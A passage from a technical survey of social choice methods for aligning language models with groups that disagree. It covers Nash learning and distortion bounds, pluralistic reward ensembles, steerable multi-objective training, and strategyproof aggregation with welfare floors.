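It uses a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, rather than one that scores each answer separately. Training approaches the solution through self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself. In practice, both players' objectives also include a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion exactly matches the unavoidable minimum, with or without the limit and however the developers choose which answers to compare. Suppose two answers are worth $u$ and $v$ to some person, and $\beta = 5$. The curve's steepest and shallowest slopes give

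$$\sigma\big(5(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.25\,u - 0.493\,v$$

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, and one of those is the policy with the highest average utility. If we average the inequality over people and answers, the left side is therefore at least zero. Writing $U$ for average utility, we get

$$0 \le 1.25\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - 0.493\,U(\pi_{\text{best}})$$

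so the best policy is worth at most 2.53 times as much. The proof for Borda has to apply the inequality twice, because a Borda winner is sure to do well only against the pool.

In the example with the niche answer, once the favourite is unavailable, Nash learning compares the other two directly and chooses the fallback. But it needs data on that comparison. If the favourite is 3,100 times as common as each of the others, only about one in five million comparisons will be between the fallback and the niche answer. The guarantee for finite samples therefore weakens as the rarest answer gets rarer.

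### Majorities, randomness and rare worst cases

A Condorcet winner can be very bad for a minority. In the running example, policy A wins every majority vote, so the maximal lottery always selects it and leaves stakeholder 3 with 2 points. Nash learning would also choose y over z in the opening example if $\beta$ were 50, even though z is worth six times as much as y on average if everyone's less-preferred answer is worth nothing to them. This sixfold gap is within Gölz and colleagues' guarantee, because the bound is 25 at that $\beta$.

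Defenders can fairly reply that no rule has a better guarantee when it uses only one comparison per person, but the guarantee concerns the average, so it offers little assurance to the people who lose. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. Its method assumes that an assistant has some information about each user, such as their settings or earlier conversations, and can give different users different lotteries. The method achieves the optimal bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, with each group's result measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

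In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 under the method, against 1.28 under Nash learning. The method gives no such protection to a group that is not on the list, and it does not help when everyone has to receive the same policy.

Random answers may also be unwelcome. A patient who asks the same medical question twice does not want the advice to depend on a draw. However, language models usually sample their answers anyway, and a maximal lottery needs to randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case a fixed answer also has a drawback, because always giving x would permanently overrule the 60 per cent who prefer z to x. A developer could make one draw per user and keep to it, which would make the answers consistent, but the answer each user got would still depend on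 chance. The lottery also does not provide proportional representation. In the cycle, 35 per cent of people rank y first, but y's probability is only 20 per cent.

Another objection is that worst cases may be rare. Brodkey and colleagues partly support this with a sharper bound for people who mostly agree. Suppose a group's best lottery leaves its members, on average, 0.02 short of what their own favourite answers would give them. With $\beta = 5$ and enough data, using Brodkey and colleagues' method or Nash learning within that group loses at most 1.53 times this shortfall, or about 0.03. When nearly everyone in the group shares a favourite that the policy is allowed to give, distortion approaches 1.

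That reassurance is weakest where people disagree, which is also where the choice of rule matters most. The coffee test is encouraging but small, and its comparisons came from a simulated Bradley–Terry model, so it does not test whether real choices follow one. I would put more weight on the result about mismatched data, because it gives developers a reason to check whether the answers people compared resemble the ones the model gives.

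### Asking better questions

A developer might want to maximise Nash welfare instead of average utility. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, Nash welfare ranks an answer worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. One comparison per person is not enough to make that choice, because an even split might mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups have strong, opposite preferences.

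Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show how much a second question adds. Utilities are again weighted sums of an answer's features, and each person's weights are hidden. Suppose the features are formality and humour, and consider two populations:

- In the first, half the people like formality and half dislike it, and nobody cares about humour.
- In the second, half the people like humour and half dislike it, and nobody cares about formality.

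Any single comparison between answers that differ in both features splits each population evenly. Asking each person two questions can separate the populations. The first question compares a plain answer with one that is more formal and slightly funnier, and the second compares the same plain answer with one that is more formal and slightly less funny. Each person in the first population chooses the more formal answer both times or neither time, while each person in the second chooses it exactly once. Each question still splits both populations evenly, so only the link between each person's two replies distinguishes them.

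One best-of-three question can reveal the same link. If we offer the plain answer and both formal ones together, half of the first population picks the plain answer and nobody in the second does. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three choices identify essentially everything in a more general model of correlated utilities, under suitable conditions on its structure.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per person is enough if it also records whether the preference is strong. The number of people required grows polynomially with the number of features and the desired accuracy. A developer can use the recovered distribution to estimate how far utilities spread around their average, penalise answers that divide people, or approximate Nash welfare. Response times might also show how strongly someone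 prefers an answer, without an extra question.

More surprisingly, Ge and colleagues find that one ordinary comparison per person identifies the answer with the highest average utility, which Gölz and colleagues had shown to be impossible in general. The results differ because Ge and colleagues let the developer pose a question in any direction, meaning any combination of differences in the features. If the directions are random and we record each question's direction when the person says yes and its opposite when they say no, then by symmetry the average of these records points along the person's weights. Averaging over everyone therefore recovers the population's average weights.

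That last step requires every person's vector of weights to have the same length, so that everyone cares equally strongly overall. This assumption excludes the hard cases in Gölz and colleagues' work, which mix people who care a great deal with people who hardly care. Real questions may also fail to cover every direction, and utilities may not be linear in the features a language model extracts from text.

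Collecting the extra information need not be expensive. InstructGPT's annotators already made more than two comparisons each, but a standard reward model treats each comparison as if it came from a different person. Grouping the comparisons by annotator would preserve the pattern in each person's choices. But if people always choose what they prefer, this would still not make one person's utilities comparable with another's.

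## Training language models for groups that disagree

When developers know which annotator gave each preference, they can use alternatives to fitting one pooled reward. Researchers have built and tested three. Developers can train a single policy that balances the groups by a stated rule, train a range of policies and let each user choose the weights, or keep several conflicting reward models so that the answers reflect the disagreement.

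### One policy for everyone

MaxMin-RLHF (Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies egalitarian welfare to language models. The developer learns a reward for each group and trains one policy to make the worst-off group's expected reward as high as possible. Multi-party RLHF (Huiying Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also learns one reward per group. According to *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025), the developer then uses a $p$-mean to combine these rewards into one and trains a policy on it.

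MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over answers and then takes the minimum across groups, so it maximises the welfare of expected returns. Multi-party RLHF combines the groups' rewards for each answer and then averages over answers, so it maximises expected welfare. Suppose three answers are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to two groups. If both methods use the minimum and we ignore the KL penalty, multi-party RLHF always gives the third answer, so each group gets 0.4. MaxMin-RLHF gives the first or second answer with equal probability, so each group gets 0.5 on average, but one group gets 0 every time.

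With multi-party RLHF, a developer who changes the welfare function has to retrain the policy. Xiong and Singh avoid this by turning the problem into a series of weighted sums, which are cheap to solve for a language model. If $\pi_i$ is the best policy for objective $i$ alone, with the KL penalty included, then the best policy for a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 is

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

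This needs no further training. In outline, the method works in rounds:

1. The developer specifies a target set, which contains every reward vector whose $p$-mean is at least some level $c$.
2. The algorithm finds the point in the target set that is nearest to the average reward vector so far.
3. It sets the weights in proportion to the remaining gaps and combines the single-objective policies with those weights.
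4. It updates the average and returns to step 2.

Suppose two available policies score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two objectives, and the target requires at least 5 on both. Starting from (10, 0), the nearest target point is (10, 5). The first policy falls short only on the second objective, so the next policy is the one that scores (0, 10). The average of the two is (5, 5), a compromise that no fixed weights on the objectives would have singled out.

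The same method works for groups that share a vector of values but weigh them differently, as in the two-level scheme of Vamplew and colleagues. Each group has its own weights, its own $p$ and its own target set. The algorithm can aim for the region where all the target sets overlap, which Xiong and Singh call consensus, or it can minimise a combination of the groups' distances from their targets. In both versions, somebody has to set each group's level $c$, and a group with a more demanding target can pull the policy further towards that target.

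All these methods need rewards that the developer can compare between groups. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work from pairwise win rates instead and aim for proportional representation. If 30 per cent of people have y as their favourite answer, the policy should give y about 30 per cent of the time. Win rates do not reveal how many people favour each answer, but they do set a ceiling. If only 40 per cent of people prefer x to z, at most 40 per cent can have x as their favourite. The algorithm uses each answer's lowest win rate as its ceiling, $u_i$, and makes the probabilities proportional to the ceilings:

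$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the previous section's majority cycle, 40, 35 and 25 per cent of people favoured x, y and z respectively. The ceilings happen to equal those shares, so the policy reproduces them, whereas the maximal lottery gave 50, 20 and 30 per cent. In the running example, the ceilings for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, although B is nobody's favourite. This error helps stakeholder 3, whose expected score is 6.25 points instead of 5 under exact proportionality.

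Kim and colleagues prove that, with $M$ answers, no method based on win rates can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share. They also prove that proportionality is incompatible with always choosing a Condorcet winner, and add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from one aim towards the other.

The proportionality score is the probability of a group's favourite answer divided by the group's share of the population, calculated for the worst-served group. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method scored 0.49 and won 60 per cent of comparisons against a film drawn at random. RLHF won 78 per cent and Nash learning won 77 per cent, but both scored 0 because they never recommended some films that had supporters.

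The language-model tests are weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and compared the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When 1,000 simulated people chose between ten colours, the worst-served group got 9 per cent of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. The fine-tuned model's win rate against the original was 62 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for DPO. In another test, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences. When the groups differed over style, the worst-served group got 50 per cent of its share, compared with 38 per cent under DPO. When they differed over the level of expertise, it got only 14 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under DPO.

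Proportionality is also an odd goal for a private conversation. If 35 per cent of users favour y, a proportional system gives each of them y only 35 per cent of the time, even though it could ask them which answer they prefer.

### Policies that users steer

Rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets users choose a trade-off after training. The developer trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each objective. Each user then chooses the weights $w_m$ for an average of the copies' parameters, $\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_m w_m\theta^{(m)}$. Two objectives need only two training runs, however many trade-offs users ask for. But *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that the method assumes averaging parameters produces a good compromise, and that training never optimises the averaged model.

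Another approach is to train a single model that is given the weights in its prompt. The developer must then decide which weights to train it on. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness, where weights near the extremes worked better.

Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the weights as training proceeds:

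1. It draws weights at random, writes them into prompts (such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and scores the model's answers on each objective.
2. It shifts the distribution of weights towards those that the current model serves worst.
3. It draws new weights from the shifted distribution and trains the model by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards.

The weights are sampled from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. This spreads training over a range of weights instead of letting it jump between single worst cases. In step 2, the algorithm replaces each reward with something close to its rank within the batch, so that an objective with numerically large rewards doesn't dominate.

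Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The next table compares training costs for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| A separate policy for each of 11 weightings | 101.9 |
| Panacea (weights built into the model's layers) | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context (target scores in the prompt) | 20.1 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 |

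MAESTRO's policies also covered the largest region of trade-offs for all three pairs of objectives tested, though a refinement of rewarded soups was about as good on humour and helpfulness. When the prompt named a pair of objectives that the model had not trained on, its answers spanned four to five times the range achieved by prompting the original model.

The meaning of "80% harmless" still depends on the reward models' units, because step 3 uses the raw rewards. Users can learn from experience what a setting does, but the percentage does not measure how much harm the answers avoid.

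Developers can also steer a model without retraining it. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the objectives as competing principals that offer the model incentives for each next token. The user's weights limit how much each principal can offer. Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium maximises the user's weighted sum of the objectives minus penalties for departing from the original model, so the user still has to choose the weights.

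Some pairs of objectives may not need a control. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) asked whether developers can tell in advance which pairs need one. They measured how often two objectives favour different answers in the training data (the conflict rate), and whether the starting model's better answers on one objective also tend to be better on the other (the correlation). They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on helpfulness and a second objective, with a range of weights.

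| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | 0.98 | all |
| Coherence | 7% | 0.91 | all |
| Complexity | 20% | 0.10 | two of five |
| Longer answers | 23% | −0.16 | one |
| Shorter answers | 77% | 0.16 | none |
| Instruction-following | 16% | 0.88 | none |
| Honesty | 18% | 0.85 | none |
| Truthfulness | 19% | 0.81 | none |

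The measurements predicted the results well for the first five objectives, where people had scored the training data, but not for the last three, where GPT-4 had scored it. The high correlations suggested that helpfulness and honesty would improve together, but the honesty score fell at every weight. The trained models had started to write long, repetitive answers, and some models' answers averaged about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with repetition suppressed, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict between honesty and helpfulness came from how the models generated text or how the evaluator scored it, so it would have been a mistake to offer users a choice between the two on that evidence.

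Tsoi and Dönmez also tested the idea behind rewarded soups. They blended two models trained at neighbouring weights and compared the blend with a model trained directly at the weight in between. The blend's helpfulness and harmlessness scores differed from the directly trained model's by an average of 1.14 points, compared with 1.69 points for the nearest existing model. Neither method reliably matched direct training. They trained each model only once, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

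### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with an ensemble of $k$ reward functions, each with a weight $\alpha_j$. If 70 per cent of people prefer a joke to a plain answer, reward functions with 70 per cent of the weight should score the joke higher. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the two shares:

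$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big] - P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right)^2\right]$$

A single reward function gives all the weight to one answer, so it can match only unanimous preferences. An ensemble can be accurate without having a member for every person. If we picked $k$ people at random and weighted their reward functions equally, the expected error would be at most $1/(4k)$, as in an opinion poll. Some ensemble of 25 functions therefore has an error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points.

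Nobody can observe people's full reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt (unless P = NP). Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train each new model on the disagreement that the existing ones fail to reproduce, then adjust the weights. In their experiments, the ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

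The method uses only the split on each pair and needs no record of who gave which label. This makes it easy to apply, but very different populations can produce the same splits. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x, so every pair splits evenly. An ensemble whose two members rank them y, x, z and z, x, y reproduces every split, but neither member ranks x first, even though half the population does. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mix of views from such data, and look for any ensemble that matches the splits.

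A calibrated ensemble might also include members with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop them with a limited increase in error, but the guarantee is informative mainly when people largely agree. Suppose the best single reward function disagrees with a random annotator 10 per cent of the time, and the ensemble's error is 0.0001. With one choice of the theorem's parameters, members that disagree with annotators more than 56 per cent of the time carry at most a quarter of the weight. Dropping them leaves an error of at most 0.07, which corresponds to a typical gap of up to 26 percentage points. If the best function disagreed 20 per cent of the time, the same parameters would raise the 56 per cent threshold to above 100 per cent, so no member would count as extreme.

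The developer trains one policy for each reward function. The system can show users answers from all of them, merge the answers into one statement, pick the policy that suits the user, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Random draws let minority views appear in some answers, but a single policy determines each answer. In the running example, random draws from an ensemble that matched the stakeholders would produce A two thirds of the time, C one third of the time, and never the compromise B. A view that 5 per cent of annotators hold would also shape about 5 per cent of the answers, even if the other 95 per cent considered it harmful.

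### Objectives that get worse and people the labels miss

Training may not produce the trade-off a developer chose. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine existing ways of combining objectives and one of their own. They trained small models on a set of maths problems, rewarding accuracy, clarity and conciseness. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved. In another test, news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness score rose, but their coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

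Unstable training explains only part of the drop in accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, it finished at 54 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when they trained it on a weighted sum of all three objectives.

Their explanation starts from a small training step of size $\eta$ that increases the combined score $s$. The average reward on objective $m$ changes by approximately

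$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

where the covariance is over the answers the model currently gives. Suppose it gives two answers equally often, worth (10, 4) and (0, 6) to two groups. The first has the larger total, so training makes it more common and the second group loses. This would happen even if an answer worth (10, 10) existed, as long as the model hardly ever produced it. The loss would then reflect what the model currently tries, not an unavoidable conflict between the groups.

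Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the maths problems rose from 36 to 44 per cent, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER did not prevent the collapse of the news summaries. The choice of model mattered as much as the method. Of the 19 affected runs, 18 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives. Lu and Jiang studied qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, but the covariance formula applies to both.

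Some people lose out before training starts. Human labels are expensive, so developers can ask a language model to predict what a person with a given profile would prefer, and these predictions are worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat human labels as a scarce resource to divide fairly. A person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent their preferences. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is then roughly proportional to

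$$s_{ij} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the error that the answer is expected to remove, $w_i$ is the person's priority, $U_i$ is their current utility and $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant. The parameter $\rho$ works like $p$ in the $p$-mean, so lower values give more weight to people whose preferences the labels capture poorly. The algorithm estimates the errors by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others, then repeatedly asks the most valuable question.

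Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of synthetic personas, with true labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. In the African collection, the worst-served tenth of personas had a utility of 77.1 per cent before any questions. Random questions raised it to 81.8 per cent, and the algorithm to 87.5 per cent with a plain average ($\rho = 1$) as the welfare function. Lowering $\rho$ to −5, which is strongly egalitarian, added only 0.1 to 0.3 points across four collections. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the personas raised their utility by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the labels and left the worst-served tenth worse off.

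A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting labels gained 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement possible with a full set of true labels. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the welfare function, the choice of function changed the trained model's scores by at most 0.13 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from finding the wrong labels. Thirteen people also ranked the models' written answers by how well they suited an imaginary user, rather than by their own preferences. The algorithm's average rank was 2.30, close to the 2.31 for full labels and better than the 2.75 for random questions.

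### When steering can replace aggregation

Steering removes the need for a welfare function when an answer matters only to the person who asked for it. If one user wants blunt comments on an essay and another wants gentle ones, both can have what they want. A rule that set one tone for everybody would needlessly leave at least one of them worse off.

Steering cannot do this when many people have to live with the same output. A forum needs one set of moderation rules, and a dam can release only one amount of water at a time. Adding a control would only replace the question of which policy to use with the question of who may set the control.

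Many cases are mixed. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. The model lists some when all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses when it is all on harmlessness. Another of their prompts asks how to make a bomb, and the people most at risk from an answer are not the ones who set the weights. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that users could use such a control to get less safe answers, and they call the choice of which trade-offs to expose a governance question. A developer can let users choose freely within limits, for instance with training that bounds the harm to any individual. But the limits apply to everyone, including people who disagree about where they should be, so setting them is still an aggregation problem. A useful test is whether anyone other than the user could reasonably object to the answer.

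That test can be hard to apply, because many private answers may together have public effects. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble to a separate model for each user partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

Even when users steer a model only for themselves, its training involves some aggregation. The reward model for harmlessness pools the judgments of annotators who disagree about what is harmful, so every setting of the control reflects that compromise. One model may also be unable to serve all weights equally well. Training on a fixed distribution of weights is utilitarian, with the distribution representing the population of users. Training with MAESTRO is closer to an egalitarian rule because it focuses on the weights the model serves worst, however few users might choose them. A developer who knew that nearly everyone wanted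 similar trade-offs might reasonably prefer the utilitarian approach.

### What laboratories have used

The language-model experiments on proportional alignment, MAESTRO, conflicting objectives, interference and the choice of whom to ask all used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Reward models, GPT-4.1 or synthetic personas usually stood in for people, so it is unclear how real groups with conflicting interests would judge a full-sized assistant trained in any of these ways.

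Laboratories seem to use simpler rules in their ordinary training. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments train on majority labels, which is a form of Copeland's rule. The developers adopted it to remove noise, not to settle disagreements.

At least one laboratory has used an explicit aggregation rule in a public-input exercise. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. To help select principles, they used a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of different opinion groups. A principle with 90 per cent support in one group and 20 per cent in another scores 0.18, while one with 50 per cent support in both scores 0.25. Like Nash welfare, the score favours options that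 leave no group with too little. Anthropic then trained a research model on the selected principles. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people and revised parts of its published guidelines for model behaviour, but the company itself decided which suggestions to adopt.

Anthropic's exercise used its rule only to choose principles. Halpern and colleagues note that this style of training still requires someone to use discretion when the principles conflict.

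## Misreported preferences and limits on individual harm

The rules described so far assume that people report their preferences honestly, but many of them reward dishonesty. Under a weighted sum, people can gain by exaggerating. In the running example, stakeholder 3 could claim rewards ten times as large and so get 11 points from C instead of 2 from A. If all three stakeholders exaggerate, the reported rewards no longer measure how much anyone cares.

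Maximizing the minimum utility gives people a reason to exaggerate how bad an option is for them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for MaxMin-RLHF. Answer x is worth 0.5 to both Ann and Ben (names added), while y is worth 0.75 to Ann and 0.375 to Ben. The method picks x, which has the higher minimum. If Ann claims that x is worth nothing to her, it picks y, which she prefers.

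People can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option in a ranking, but they can still put the options in a false order. If stakeholder 3 falsely ranks B above C, B ties with A on the Borda count instead of losing by a point. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### What the theorems rule out

Suppose a voting rule accepts any ranking from each voter, always names one winner, and can elect at least three options. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that if such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins. The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, and majority voting is then strategyproof.

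Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rules that return a lottery. Such a rule is strategyproof if lying never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the voter's ranking. Every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of rules that only one voter can affect and rules that confine the result to a fixed pair of options. If the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another, the only possibility is random dictatorship, which draws a voter with probabilities fixed in advance and picks that voter's favourite. This result assumes that rankings have no ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties keeps both properties.

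Some properties of reward vectors do not avoid the theorems' conclusions. Policies can randomise, but the 1977 theorem covers lotteries. Stakeholders can report cardinal rewards instead of rankings, but Aanund Hylland showed that random dictatorship is still the only option in the classical setting. If each action has its own feature, stakeholders can rank the actions in any order, which satisfies the theorems' assumption that every ranking is possible.

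Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and everyone shares a second choice worth almost 1. All other answers are worth almost nothing to them. Random dictatorship always picks one person's favourite, so the average utility is about 0.01, while the shared second choice would give almost 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use such a case to show that, with $k$ annotators, a strategyproof method can get as little as $1/k$ of the best average utility.

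Their proof works for methods that always pick a single answer. It has a gap for methods that choose by lottery, because it checks that people can't gain by misreporting under only one set of utilities per ranking, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires this for every set of utilities that fits the ranking.

When a few features describe a great many choices, most rankings of policies cannot occur. This smaller range of possible preferences can allow more rules to be strategyproof.

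### One vector for everyone's gains and losses

Wojtowicz and colleagues study this case. Their model repeatedly chooses between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, as in linear social choice. For request $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the first option's features minus the second's, and let $p_z$ be the model's chance of picking the first. Person $n$, with weights $\theta_n$, gains $\theta_n \cdot \alpha_z$ whenever the model picks the first option instead of the second. Compared with a coin toss, that person's average gain is therefore

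$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\theta_n\cdot\alpha_z\right] = \theta_n\cdot\psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right]$$

The vector $\psi$ is the model's impact. It has one entry per feature, however many requests or people there are, and it contains everything we need to work out each person's welfare.

Suppose an assistant receives two equally common requests and can answer each boldly or cautiously. On request P, the bold answer is 8 points more helpful and 4 points less safe. On request Q, the cautious answer is 8 points safer and 4 points less helpful. If the assistant is bold on P with probability $p$ and cautious on Q with probability $q$, its impact on helpfulness and safety is

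$$\psi = \left(p-\tfrac12\right)(4,-2) + \left(q-\tfrac12\right)(-2,4)$$

Always being bold gives (3, −3), and always being cautious gives (−3, 3). Being bold on P and cautious on Q gives (1, 1), and the reverse gives (−1, −1). Other probabilities give the rest of the parallelogram with these four corners. The set is convex because we can average the probabilities behind any two impacts, and doing so averages the impacts.

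A real model computes all its probabilities from one set of weights, so it cannot set each of them freely. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the model chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, each impact inside the boundary can still be achieved by some set of weights, and large enough weights can bring the impact arbitrarily close to the boundary.

Now suppose stakeholders 1 and 2 put a weight of 1 on helpfulness and none on safety, while stakeholder 3 puts a weight of 0.5 on safety and none on helpfulness. Five rules give these results, where a floor of 0 means that nobody may do worse than under coin tosses:

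| Rule | Impact | Stakeholders 1 and 2 (each) | Stakeholder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | (3, −3) | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Majority vote on each request | (3, −3) | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Random dictatorship | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest minimum | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

### Two strategyproof rules

Maximising the total is not strategyproof here. If stakeholder 3 claims a weight of 2 on safety, the assistant moves to (1, 1). This raises stakeholder 3's true welfare from −1.5 to 0.5 but lowers the true total from 4.5 to 2.5.

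Voting request by request removes this opportunity. The developer uses each person's report only to work out which option they prefer on each request. Any voting rule works if an extra vote for an option never lowers its chance of being chosen and the model always follows a unanimous vote. A person's welfare is a sum over requests, and on each request they control only their own vote, so voting for the option they prefer can never hurt them. An honest report votes this way on every request.

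This argument requires each person's utilities to add up across requests. Someone who cares about the overall pattern, such as whether a hospital ever gives a kidney to an older patient, might gain by voting falsely in some cases.

Random dictatorship is the version in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. The developer need not draw a person at random each time, because one fixed model can have the same average impact. In the example, that model would give the bold answer two thirds of the time on both requests.

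Both rules ignore how strongly people feel. If stakeholder 3's true weight on safety were 2, nobody's votes would change, and either rule would produce a total of 0, compared with 4 at (1, 1). Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare, whatever probabilities the developer gives each person. In the worst cases, a few people have strong preferences and a large majority have weak, opposite ones. The loss is small when people's weights are close to the average.

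Ordinary RLHF is related to these rules. If the training requests match those in deployment, a model that picks between two options at the rates its reward model predicts has the same impact as one that draws a random annotator for each request and copies their choice. This is strategyproof if annotators can only decide which option to choose. If their choices are noisy, however, they can gain influence by exaggerating. For example, under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by half a point would choose it 62 per cent of the time, but could exaggerate by choosing it every time. A careful annotator who always chooses the answer they prefer gains the same influence without meaning to.

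By contrast, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that RLHF's implicit Borda count gives annotators reasons to misreport their preferences. The two findings are compatible because they concern different settings. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that samples between two options, whereas annotators can benefit from false rankings when training pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring of three or more answers.

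### Floors for people and groups

Limits on harm fit the same geometry. The developer maximises total welfare subject to a floor $b_n$ for each person:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \sum_n w_n\,\theta_n\cdot\psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n\cdot\psi \ge b_n \;\text{ for every } n$$

Each floor is a linear constraint on the set of possible impacts, so this is a linear program. A floor of 0 for everyone can always be met by tossing coins. In the example, this floor moves the assistant from (3, −3) along the edge towards (1, 1) until stakeholder 3's impact reaches 0. The assistant still always answers P boldly, but it now answers Q cautiously 75 per cent of the time.

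Protecting the worst-off is a special case. The developer finds the highest floor that everyone can have at once, then maximises the total subject to that floor. In the example, this floor is 0.6.

A binding floor works like extra weight for the person it protects. In the example, the floor of 0 has the same effect as counting stakeholder 3 twice, except that double counting alone would leave every point on the edge from (3, −3) to (1, 1) tied.

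A floor can also be set as a fraction of what each person could gain or lose, which avoids comparing units between people. For a group, the developer can put a floor under its members' average welfare, but one member can still lose heavily while the average stays above the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the opposite limit, a cap on how much everyone else may lose from accommodating one person.

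Floors are not strategyproof, because they give stakeholders a reason to overstate how much they would be harmed. Suppose stakeholder 3 claims to dislike helpfulness as much as they like safety. To keep them from losing under these reported preferences, the assistant has to move to (1, 1), which gives them 0.5 instead of 0 under their true preferences.

### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rules on four sets of real choices:

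- **Kidney allocation:** people chose between two patients described by five features, such as years of life gained and years spent waiting. Each person made about 400 comparisons.
- **Food distribution:** 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a charity, made 45 comparisons each between possible recipients of donated food.
- **Language-model responses:** 2,387 annotators compared responses, which the researchers reduced to 15 features.
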